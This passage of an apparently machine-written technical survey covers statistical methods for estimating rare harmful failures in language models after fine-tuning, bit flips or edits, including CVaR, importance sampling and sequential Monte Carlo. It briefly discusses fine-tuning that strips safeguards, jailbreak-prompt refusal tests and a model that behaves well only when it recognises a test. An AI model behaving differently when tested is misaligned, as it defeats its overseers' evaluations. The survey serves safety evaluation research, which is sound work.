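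Repetition can isolate the effect of the training seed in a similar way. Researchers train several models, give each of them the whole test K times, and have the judge label every answer afresh. Let V_within be the average variance between repeated tests of the same model, and V_between the variance between the models' mean scores. Then

variance due to the training seed ≈ V_between − V_within / K.

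Suppose K = 4, V_within = 8 and V_between = 9. The seed variance is then about 9 − 8/4 = 7, a standard deviation of 2.6 points. With only one test per model, the variance between scores would be about 7 + 8 = 15, a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and over half of that variance would be noise. Fraser and colleagues repeated the test five times on some of their models and found that the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before, so a noise estimate from the original model may be too low.

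Repetition averages out the judge's random errors but not the errors it makes every time. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports substantial fixed differences between judges for all the models it covers. An error that is the same for every model cancels out in comparisons between seeds, but a judge may also misread one model's style more often than another's. Wang adds that repeated answers do not reduce the noise from the choice of questions, so a seed that looks bad on one set of prompts may not look bad on another.

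Chang and colleagues used WildGuard as their judge, but it missed many refusals, and a check of its labels reduced the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Models with the same pre-training often give nearly identical answers, so WildGuard could have repeated its mistakes across them and made them look more alike than they were. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The correlation was still higher for models with the same pre-training, by 0.156 with the hand labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's, so WildGuard's mistakes do not explain the main result.

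### Too few seeds to see a tail

The studies with many seeds measured skills, while those that measured safety used between two and five.

| Study | Kind of training | Seeds per setting | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Fine-tuning on insecure code | 2 | Alignment |
| Chang and colleagues | Pre-training and post-training | 3 and 2 (4 for one set of data) | Refusals of jailbreak prompts |
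| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning in Greek | 3 | Accuracy |
| Fraser and colleagues | Harmless fine-tuning | 5 | Harmful requests fulfilled |
| *Through the Looking Glass* | Pre-training | 8 | Perplexity |
| *PolyPythias* | Pre-training | 10 | Training dynamics and language skills |
| Zhao and colleagues | Training from scratch, or with new final layers | 80 to 250 | Arithmetic, grammar and multiple-choice questions |

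A handful of seeds can show that results vary, but not how often a run goes badly wrong. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of sudden failures in adversarial training, notes that zero failures in four seeds is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Fraser and colleagues' 20 ordinary fine-tuning runs included no extreme outlier, but even if the runs are treated as a single group, that is compatible with a rate as high as about one in seven. Single edits wrecked GPT-J at a rate of one in 258. If seeds removed a model's safeguards at that rate, 20 runs would have only about a 7% chance of including such a case, and 150 runs, as many as Chang and colleagues trained, would have slightly less than an even chance.

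Three runs are also too few to estimate the ordinary spread between seeds well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even if 4.4 is correct, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably, and about 40 to detect an effect half that size.

Cost explains some of this, but less for fine-tuning than for pre-training. Chang and colleagues cite pre-training runs of a model with seven billion weights that took about 15,000 processor-hours each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o once on insecure code cost about $32 in early 2025, so a hundred seeds would have cost about $3,200, plus the cost of testing.

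## How can the tail be measured, and how many trials does it take?

Random bit flips wrecked OPT-125M in 26 of Liu and Chen's 500 trials, a rate of 5.2%. At that rate, three trials have an 85% chance of including no failure (0.948³), and eight trials have a 65% chance. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 57 trials. Measuring how often failures happen, or how bad they are, takes many more trials.

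### Four measures

As before, H is the harm score of a randomly changed model, and higher is worse. Suppose n independent trials give the scores H₁ to Hₙ.

- The **exceedance probability** is the chance that the harm is above a threshold τ, or p = P(H > τ). The share of trials above τ is an estimate of it.
- The **quantile**, or value at risk, at level α is the smallest h for which P(H ≤ h) ≥ α.
- The **conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the mean of the worst 1 − α of outcomes. If q(u) is the quantile at level u, then CVaR = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1.
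- The **maximum** is the largest of the n scores. It exceeds τ with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows these measures for the invented example of ten fine-tuned models with harm scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 80.

| Measure | Value | Value if the worst model scored 60 | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm above 50 | 10% | 10% | How far a score is above the threshold |
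| 80% quantile | 3 | 3 | How bad the worst 20% are |
| 80% CVaR | 42 | 32 | How the harm is divided among the worst 20% |
| Maximum of ten | 80 | 60 | Every model except the worst |

An exceedance probability can miss differences in how bad the worst trial is. In one of Liu and Chen's comparisons, neither their rotation nor FaR, a rival defence that rewires vulnerable connections, had any failures in 1,000 trials on any of four models. But the worst perplexity on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 30.4 with FaR and 15.5 with the rotation.

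A quantile can also miss a risk that comes from combining models. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) explain this problem for financial losses in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* Suppose a service relies on two edited models, each with an independent 4% chance of causing 100 units of harm and otherwise causing none. The 95% quantile of harm is zero for each model. The chance that at least one causes harm is 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of their total harm is 100. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs.

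CVaR can be miscalculated when scores tie. *SHARP*, which compares language models by the mean of their worst 5% of prompts, uses the formula E[H | H ≥ q(α)]. This matches the integral when scores vary continuously, but ties can make it include too many scores. In the ten-model example, the 80% quantile is 3 and four models score 3 or more, so the formula averages four models instead of two and gives 22.5 instead of 42. Harm scores often tie because they are counts of answers, so it is safer to sort the scores and average exactly the chosen worst fraction.

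### How stable the measures are

OPT-125M's 95% quantile is the 475th of its 500 perplexities, sorted from lowest to highest. Since 474 copies stayed at or below 100, the 475th is the lowest perplexity among the 26 copies that failed. If one fewer copy had failed, the quantile would have been at or below 100.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that whenever few outcomes lie near the quantile, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can move the quantile by a large amount, however many trials one runs. CVaR may hardly move. For example, if a model's harm is 80 with probability 4.9% and zero otherwise, the 95% quantile is 0 and the 95% CVaR is 78.4. If the probability rises to 5.1%, both are 80.

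CVaR's weakness is that it depends heavily on the few most extreme scores. The worst copy of OPT-125M had a perplexity of 6,442. If the other 25 failures had averaged 200 (an invented figure), the mean of all 26 would be 440, so that one copy would have more than doubled the mean. In *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, needs a larger sample than a quantile for the same accuracy.

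Mulumudi and colleagues calculated how much worse this gets when tails are heavy. Their limit on the error in CVaR shrinks with the number of trials in proportion to

n^(−λ/(1+λ)),

where λ is at most 1 and is smaller for heavier tails. With λ = 1, which requires a finite variance, 100 times as many trials reduce the limit tenfold. With λ = 0.25, they reduce it only 2.5-fold, and no method can achieve a better rate without stronger assumptions. The researchers also constructed a case in which one of two options truly has the lower CVaR, but adding or removing a single observation can reverse their order in the sample. The probability of such a reversal falls only slowly as the sample grows.

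These slow rates matter for perplexity, which has no upper limit. They don't apply to a harm score between 0 and 100, because its variance is always finite. Taking the logarithm of perplexity, which turns 100 into 4.6 and 6,442 into 8.8, makes CVaR much less dependent on the worst trial and leaves the failure rate unchanged. However, CVaR is then a mean of logarithms, which is harder to interpret.

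Mulumudi and colleagues propose a more robust estimate for samples that contain corrupted values. It caps extreme losses and takes the median over blocks of data. But in a test of damaged models, the extreme values may be the collapses the test is meant to detect. Emmer and colleagues make a similar point about insurance, where very large claims are real events and are often better documented than small ones.

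The maximum is the least stable of the four, and it tends to grow with the number of trials, so one can't compare maxima from studies of different sizes. It can also stay far below the true worst case. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, discuss chips that store a network's weights in slightly inaccurate memory cells. In simulations, average accuracy looked settled after 100,000 random runs, but a deliberate search then found weight errors within the same limits that raised some networks' error rates to nearly 100%. Because such combinations of weight errors may be extremely rare, they recommend that engineers use a quantile, the accuracy that only the worst 1% of chips fall below.

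### How many trials

A count of failures gives an exact confidence interval for the failure rate. For 26 failures in 500 trials, the interval runs from 3.4% to 7.5%. The lower end is the rate at which 26 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 26 or fewer would. The figure of 57 trials at the start of this section is uncertain because it depends on this rate. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would take 87 trials at 3.4% and 39 at 7.5%.

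When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, use the same formula to limit how often two versions of a model disagree on new text. For Liu and Chen's rotation, zero failures in 1,000 trials still allow a failure rate of 0.3%.

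| Model | Failures | Trials | Failure rate | Exact 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 26 | 500 | 5.2% | 3.4% to 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 1,000 | 3.4% | 2.4% to 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| Any of the last four with rotation | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | At most 0.3% |

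The failure counts alone can't show that rotation helps the Llama models, since the limits with and without it overlap. The evidence for Qwen2.5-7B is much stronger, partly because Liu and Chen used the same 1,000 random seeds for every defence. For 34 of those seeds, the model failed without rotation and survived with it, and the reverse never happened. If rotation made no difference, the chance of a split that one-sided would be less than one in a billion.

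Rarer failures take proportionally more trials to detect. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, you need 299 trials if the failure rate is 1%, about 770 if it is one in 258 (the rate for single edits to GPT-J), and 2,995 if it is one in 1,000.

Precise estimation takes more trials than detection. Estimating a failure rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,900 trials. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 5.2% of the time and one that fails half as often requires about 870 trials of each.

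### How noisy answers create a false tail

A short test can produce a tail where there is none. Suppose that 1,000 changed models all give harmful answers exactly 5% of the time. Each answers 20 requests, and the threshold for a bad model is a harm score above 15%. A model exceeds it if at least four of its answers are harmful, which has a probability of

1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 + 0.060) = 1.6%,

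where the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three harmful answers. About 16 of the identical models will seem to be in the tail, and there is a 92% chance that the worst of them scores 25% or more.

Collecting more answers from each model reduces false alarms. With 200 requests per model, the probability of a false alarm would be less than one in a million. Testing more models doesn't help. With 10,000 models there would be about 160 false alarms, and the confidence interval would be narrower but centred on the same wrong rate.

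A bad model can also pass by chance. A model that gives harmful answers 25% of the time has a 23% chance of staying within the 15% threshold on a test of 20 requests.

Banks and insurers face the same problem when they simulate many economic scenarios and then estimate the loss in each from a limited number of further simulations, called inner simulations. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) describes each estimated loss as the true loss plus noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of inner simulations, so halving the noise takes four times as many. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) gives the example of 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 inner simulations each, a million in all.

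Testing every model briefly and then retesting those above the threshold with fresh answers takes fewer trials. In the example, the chance that any of the 16 false alarms exceeds the threshold again is only about 23%. The final scores must come from the retest alone, because the first scores are high partly by luck. A brief first test will still miss some of the bad models.

### A test protocol

A full test of a model's tail risk could have six steps.

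1. **Choose the distribution of changes.** For memory faults, this means a number format and an error rate. For fine-tuning, it means a rule for drawing both the training data and the random seed. If only the seed varies, the result applies only to that dataset.
2. **Fix the harm score, the threshold and the number of trials in advance.** Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can place it just above the worst score and report no failures. Liu and Chen chose a perplexity of 100 because it was above the normal range of every model they tested, and also reported the worst perplexities so that readers need not rely on that threshold.
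3. **Draw the changes independently.** When comparing two models or defences, use the same random seeds for both where possible. Keep models that crash or write gibberish in the count, as a separate kind of failure.
4. **Give every changed model the same prompts, and sample several answers to each.** Put the original model through the whole test repeatedly as well. Its weights don't change, so the share of its runs above the threshold shows how often noise alone causes a false alarm.
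5. **Compare the answers with the original model's, prompt by prompt.** Count new harmful answers separately from harmful answers that have disappeared.
6. **Report the tail with its uncertainty.** Give the number of failures and trials, the exact interval, a quantile, the CVaR and the worst score. Publishing all the individual scores lets others apply a different threshold.

Suppose a team tests 300 fine-tuned models on the same 100 prompts, with five answers per prompt, for a total of 150,000 answers. If no model fails, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate among such models is below 1%. Fine-tuning the 300 models will usually cost more than testing them.

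### Extrapolating beyond the trials

Extreme-value theory can estimate the probability of failures rarer than any in the test. It uses the pattern among the highest observed scores to predict still higher ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to prompts, with the model's weights fixed.

They first estimate the probability p that each prompt produces a harmful answer, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit. They then take the ten highest scores in the test. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they fit the straight line

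log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, and they can calculate it for an n much larger than their test.

They tried this with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

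The same calculation could work for weight changes if the tail were a single smooth curve. Suppose one damaged copy in ten has a perplexity above 30 and one in 100 has a perplexity above 35. If each further tenfold step in rarity also adds 5, one copy in 10,000 will be above 45. But suppose one copy in 5,000 also collapses, with a perplexity in the thousands. A test of 1,000 copies has an 82% chance of including no collapse. Extrapolating from that test would still give about 45, although the true one-in-10,000 level is in the thousands.

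Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error in such forecasts into three main parts.

- Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high when the line rests on only ten of them.
- Curvature in the tail makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than the line assumes, and too high if it is lighter.
- A rare separate group that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low.

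They then tested the method on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. Jones and colleagues got better results with prompts that a single model had written from the same instructions, so those prompts may have been less likely to contain a separate group.

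Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model until its highest scores lie close to a line. In a game where users try to extract a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. They didn't test whether this fine-tuning makes the effects of weight changes more predictable.

Separate groups are a serious problem for weight changes because one flipped bit or one edit can make a working model useless. A test of 250 of the original ROME edits to GPT-J would have had a 38% chance of including no collapse. In that case, its ten highest perplexities would all have come from edits that did little harm. After 1,000 trials without a collapse, the collapse rate could still be as high as 0.3%, even if the other scores fit a line well.

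### The same measures for changes to inputs

Researchers have applied these measures to changed inputs for longer than to changed weights. In work on probabilistic robustness, they add random noise to an image and ask how often a classifier still labels it correctly. For an image x with the correct label y, noise δ and classifier f, the robustness is

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y).

One minus this figure is an exceedance probability, with failure defined as a wrong label. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 image classifiers in this way. It reports the average of PR(x) over images and the share of images for which PR(x) is at least 99%. For one ordinarily trained network under mild noise, the average was 97.6%, but only 89.8% of the images reached 99%. Both percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

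Some researchers also train networks to reduce the CVaR of the loss over random noise. In PRBench, this improved robustness to noise. Training on worst-case noise improved it more, but also reduced accuracy on clean images more.

Testing random changes to a model's weights takes much more compute than testing random changes to its inputs. Each weight trial requires a new copy of the model and a whole set of prompts, while a classifier can process thousands of noisy images in seconds.

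### Does the answer depend on the chosen distribution?

The main objection to all these measures is that the result depends on which changes one samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* makes this dependence explicit for prompts by defining a tail in terms of the model, the measure of harm and the distribution of prompts together. The choice of sample can also have a large effect for weight changes. ROME edits collapsed GPT-2-XL about a hundred times as often on one set of facts as on another.

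The shape of the noise also affects measured robustness. Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of the same image classifier with three kinds of noise at the same nominal strength. The table gives the average robustness.

| Training | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| With uniform noise | 70.5% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| With Laplace noise | 84.4% | 66.4% | 65.2% |
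| With Gaussian noise | 85.3% | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| With worst-case noise | 94.9% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The percentages differ by up to 22 points between kinds of noise, but the five versions rank in the same order each time. So a test with a somewhat unrealistic distribution may still show which model is better, even if the failure rate it estimates is wrong. But these three kinds of noise are fairly similar, and a ranking under random noise might not hold under fine-tuning.

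The objection applies equally to averages such as VISAGE, so it is a reason to state the distribution alongside the result rather than go back to the mean.

One can also add a margin to the estimate in case the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, estimate the risk of a small self-driving car or an underwater vehicle in simulation, then add a margin that depends on how far the real vehicle's path could differ from the simulated one. Similarly, if the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions of weight changes is at most d, the failure rates differ by at most d, so d can serve as the margin.

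This works for common failures but not for very rare ones. With d = 1%, if the estimated failure rate is 5.2%, the true rate could be anywhere from 4.2% to 6.2%, which is still useful. If the estimate is 0.01%, the true rate could be just over 1%, about a hundred times as high. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result, that two distributions can be extremely close by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough out in the tail.

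For a limited set of changes, there is no need to choose a distribution. Eamaz and Soltanalian identify weights in a model's output layer that can be set to zero or reversed in sign, in any combination, without changing any of the model's predictions on a fixed set of texts. It doesn't matter how likely each combination is, because none of them changes a prediction. This guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary changes such as fine-tuning, and for new texts they again have to sample and calculate a confidence limit.

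The objection is more serious when less is known about the changes. Engineers can measure the error rate of memory chips, and a company that edits facts in a model can sample from its own past requests. The developer of an open model knows much less, because anyone can fine-tune the model on any data. The developer can report a failure rate for each of several plausible kinds of training data, but has no sound basis for combining them into one rate.

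## How can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If an event has probability p, estimating p from N independent trials gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np). *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) calculates that reducing this error to 1% for a one-in-a-million event takes ten billion simulations. Even a 30% error takes about 11 million simulations.

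Several methods can estimate rare failures with far fewer trials than direct sampling. Most researchers who apply them to language models vary the prompts or answers rather than the weights, so using them for weight changes takes some extra work.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x under the distribution of interest and q(x) its probability under the substitute. Let h(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. After k draws from q, the estimate is

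P(failure) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the importance weight. If a failure is 1,000 times as common under q as under p, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

For example, let x follow a standard normal distribution and let failure mean x > 4. The true probability is 0.0000317, or one in 31,600, so 1,000 ordinary draws have a 97% chance of including no failure. If we instead draw from a normal distribution with mean 4, about half the draws fail. Each failure gets a weight of exp(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. With 1,000 draws, the estimate has a relative standard error of 6.7%. Ordinary sampling would need seven million draws to reach the same relative error.

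Engineers use the same method for events that depend on many random quantities. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates the probability that a slope of randomly varying soil will collapse. The estimate from 300 shifted draws was 0.00091, with an interval from 0.00065 to 0.0012. Three hundred ordinary draws would usually have included no collapse. Fitting a standard curve to ordinary draws gave an estimate 2.7 times as high.

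A badly chosen q can lose most of the benefit. If we move the mean to 8 in the first example, nearly every draw fails, but the method reduces the number of draws needed, compared with ordinary sampling, by a factor of only about three instead of 7,000. Nearly 90% of true failures lie between 4 and 4.5, and 1,000 draws centred on 8 have an 82% chance of including none from that range. The estimate is then usually far too low, and its calculated error bar is too small. A single draw that carries most of the total weight is one warning sign.

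### A less safe model as the substitute

Angell, Singhal and colleagues apply this to harmful answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that a short test can miss many such answers. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature one, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

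To estimate the probability for each request, they sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, let a judge model label the answers, and weight each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the less safe version).

They tested this on five models with between 1 billion and about 14 billion weights. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often models agree excessively with the user or make up facts, and it reduced the number of samples most where the behaviour was rarest.

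The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, and a request whose true probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being left out. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4.

The less safe version must also stay close to the original. An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the less safe version, the answer's weight is 1/1.05²⁰⁰, or about 0.00006. Small differences per token produce very unequal weights, so making this version even less safe eventually increases the error. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and any systematic mistake by the judge biases the estimate.

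An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. Rewording one request, with no attempt at a jailbreak, raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

However, estimates for single prompts can be used to forecast risk across many prompts. Jones and colleagues' extreme-value method needs such an estimate for every prompt it starts from. Because sampling took a lot of compute, they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst-case risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace that probability. In their test on reworded requests, estimates for 30% of the prompts predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% well.

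### Reaching the tail in stages

Sequential Monte Carlo splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. For rising thresholds b₁ < b₂ < … < τ,

P(H > τ) = P(H > b₁) × P(H > b₂ | H > b₁) × … × P(H > τ | H > last threshold before τ).

If each of four factors is 0.1, the product is one in 10,000, but no single stage involves anything rarer than one in ten.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues use a version called RareTrap to measure how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long or repetitive answer. A fixed rule turns 200 normally distributed numbers into a 40-token prompt, so changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt.

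1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and score the answers.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores and set the next threshold at the lowest of these.
3. Make 900 new prompts by repeatedly changing the numbers behind the 100, in a way that preserves their original distribution. Reject any change that takes the score below the threshold.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target, then multiply the shares.

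For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. About a third of the last set reached the target, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers. Ordinary sampling would have found only one or two failures in that many. If the prompts in each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 17%. It is larger in practice because the new prompts resemble the ones they came from.

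The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. For ten open models given prompts from the same distribution, estimates ranged from 0.4% to 100%. In each of four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues don't claim the same accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

The prompts are artificial, so these are not rates for ordinary use. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, changing the model that defines the prompts reduced the estimate for long answers from 54.5% to 0.9%.

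The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it needs a score that rises as prompts get closer to causing a failure. Answer length works because prompts that produce 8,000 tokens are often close to prompts that produce 20,000. If prompts one word away from a dangerous prompt scored no higher than harmless ones, selecting the highest-scoring prompts at each stage would not bring the search closer to the dangerous prompt.

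*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied this method to neural networks, on the grounds that importance sampling works poorly in many dimensions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method that follows partly written answers from one checkpoint to the next. It includes a proof that when several rare events are estimated at once, the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of weighted answers.

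### Using the difference between two models

Developers often have two versions of a model, one of which fails much more often than the other. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the two and extrapolate to the safer one. They blend the models' logits, the scores from which a model calculates its next-word probabilities, and leave both sets of weights as they are:

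blended logits = α × (original) + (1 − α) × (less safe version).

They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to α = 1, which is the original model. If compliance were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the forecast would be 0.1%.

The straight line is partly justified. If the answer depended on a single choice between two tokens, the log-odds of complying would be exactly linear in α, and for small probabilities, odds and probabilities are nearly equal. But a model can comply in many ways. Suppose one way becomes rapidly less likely as α rises, while another stays at 0.1% throughout. The measurements mostly reflect the first way, but the original model complies mostly in the second, so the line underestimates its probability of complying.

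Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests. They took the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to identify the ones it complied with at least once in 100,000 answers. Their method sorted the requests as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling did. But a method can sort well without estimating probabilities accurately, since multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the order unchanged.

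The estimates may also be too high for some requests. With 100 answers at each α, the lowest measurable rate above zero is 1%. A point with a true rate of 0.1% usually gives a measured rate of zero, and the fit leaves it out. When the fit does include such a point, its measured rate is at least ten times the true rate.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), which Aranguri wrote with Tom McGrath, goes the other way and exaggerates the difference that training made:

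amplified logits = after + α × (after − before).

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad. On one unrelated question, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. They also examined OLMo 2 1B during a later stage of training. After 5% of that stage, the model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. By the end of the stage, the model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification.

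Amplification assumes that the unwanted behaviour lies in the direction training moved the model. It would miss a fault that the model had both before and after training, and if α is too large the answers stop making sense. Goodfire presents amplification as a way to discover behaviours and warns that it overstates how common they are. Importance sampling could correct for this by using the amplified model as the substitute, since the probabilities of each answer under both models are available. The unequal weights of long answers would still be a problem.

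### Estimates without a failing example

Importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo must find failures to estimate how likely they are. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) that this makes them inadequate for catastrophic behaviour. The inputs that cause it may be too rare for any search to find, and a model that behaves well only when it classifies an input as a test might not fail during the search. Such a model would still occasionally misclassify inputs, so its probability of catastrophe should be higher than an honest model's, even if nobody could find an example.

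One proposal is to calculate the probability of a failure from the network's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. One version of the method approximates the first layer's activations with a normal distribution, uses it to calculate the best-fitting normal distribution for the next layer, and repeats this step until it reaches the output.

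The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the features are independent. If the 20 features were always active on the same inputs, the probability would be one in 100 instead of 10⁻⁴⁰. The probability for a real network is presumably somewhere in between, and we may not be able to tell where from ordinary inputs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random inputs made a particular token the model's most probable output, for tokens where the true probability of this was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities with about four billion samples, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

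The Alignment Research Center's main structural method splits each final activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 activations into about four billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts are independent. The method performed better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which the center acknowledged its methods had not surpassed in experiments.

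Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Importance sampling must fail on this model because finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

A later test was less favourable to importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that it often found no triggering input and so estimated the probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without that adjustment and added a sequential Monte Carlo method that searches among activations instead of inputs.

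Which method did best depended on the penalty for errors. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the older structural method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. The older method could win when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The new method relies on the assumption that a fitted distribution describes the activations well far out in the tail.

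The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks. *Competing with sampling* gives its goal for 2025 as outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks output. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton explains ARC's central conjecture that a method based on a network's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as sampling can. A news summary, PulseAugur's *New mechanistic estimation method outperforms sampling for wide random MLPs*, reports that a structural method now does better than sampling on wide networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator that a model can't fool, then train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. So far, the evidence comes from networks much simpler than a modern language model.

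### Shifting the noise on the weights

No one seems to have published a test of these methods for estimating how often random weight changes make a language model fail. The mathematics applies directly when the changes are Gaussian noise, and shows when importance sampling would work.

Suppose every weight gets independent noise with standard deviation σ. To make failures more common, add a fixed shift of length m along a direction u of length one. If t is the total movement along u, a draw's importance weight is

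w = exp(−m × t/σ² + m²/(2σ²)).

The shift leaves all other directions unchanged, so they cancel, and having billions of weights does no harm in itself. The average of w² over shifted draws is exp(m²/σ²) and the average of w is 1, so the variance of w is

exp(m²/σ²) − 1.

This is 1.7 for a shift of σ, 54 for 2σ and 8.9 million for 4σ. Long shifts can still work, because only the weights of failed models enter the estimate. If all failures lie beyond a flat boundary at distance m along u, the calculation is the same as in the one-dimensional example, where a shift of 4σ worked very well. If failures are unrelated to u, the number of trials needed rises by a factor of exp(m²/σ²).

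| Length of shift | Failures begin at that distance along u | Failures unrelated to u |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 3.6 times fewer trials than ordinary sampling | 2.7 times as many |
| 2σ | 18 times fewer | 55 times as many |
| 3σ | 220 times fewer | 8,100 times as many |
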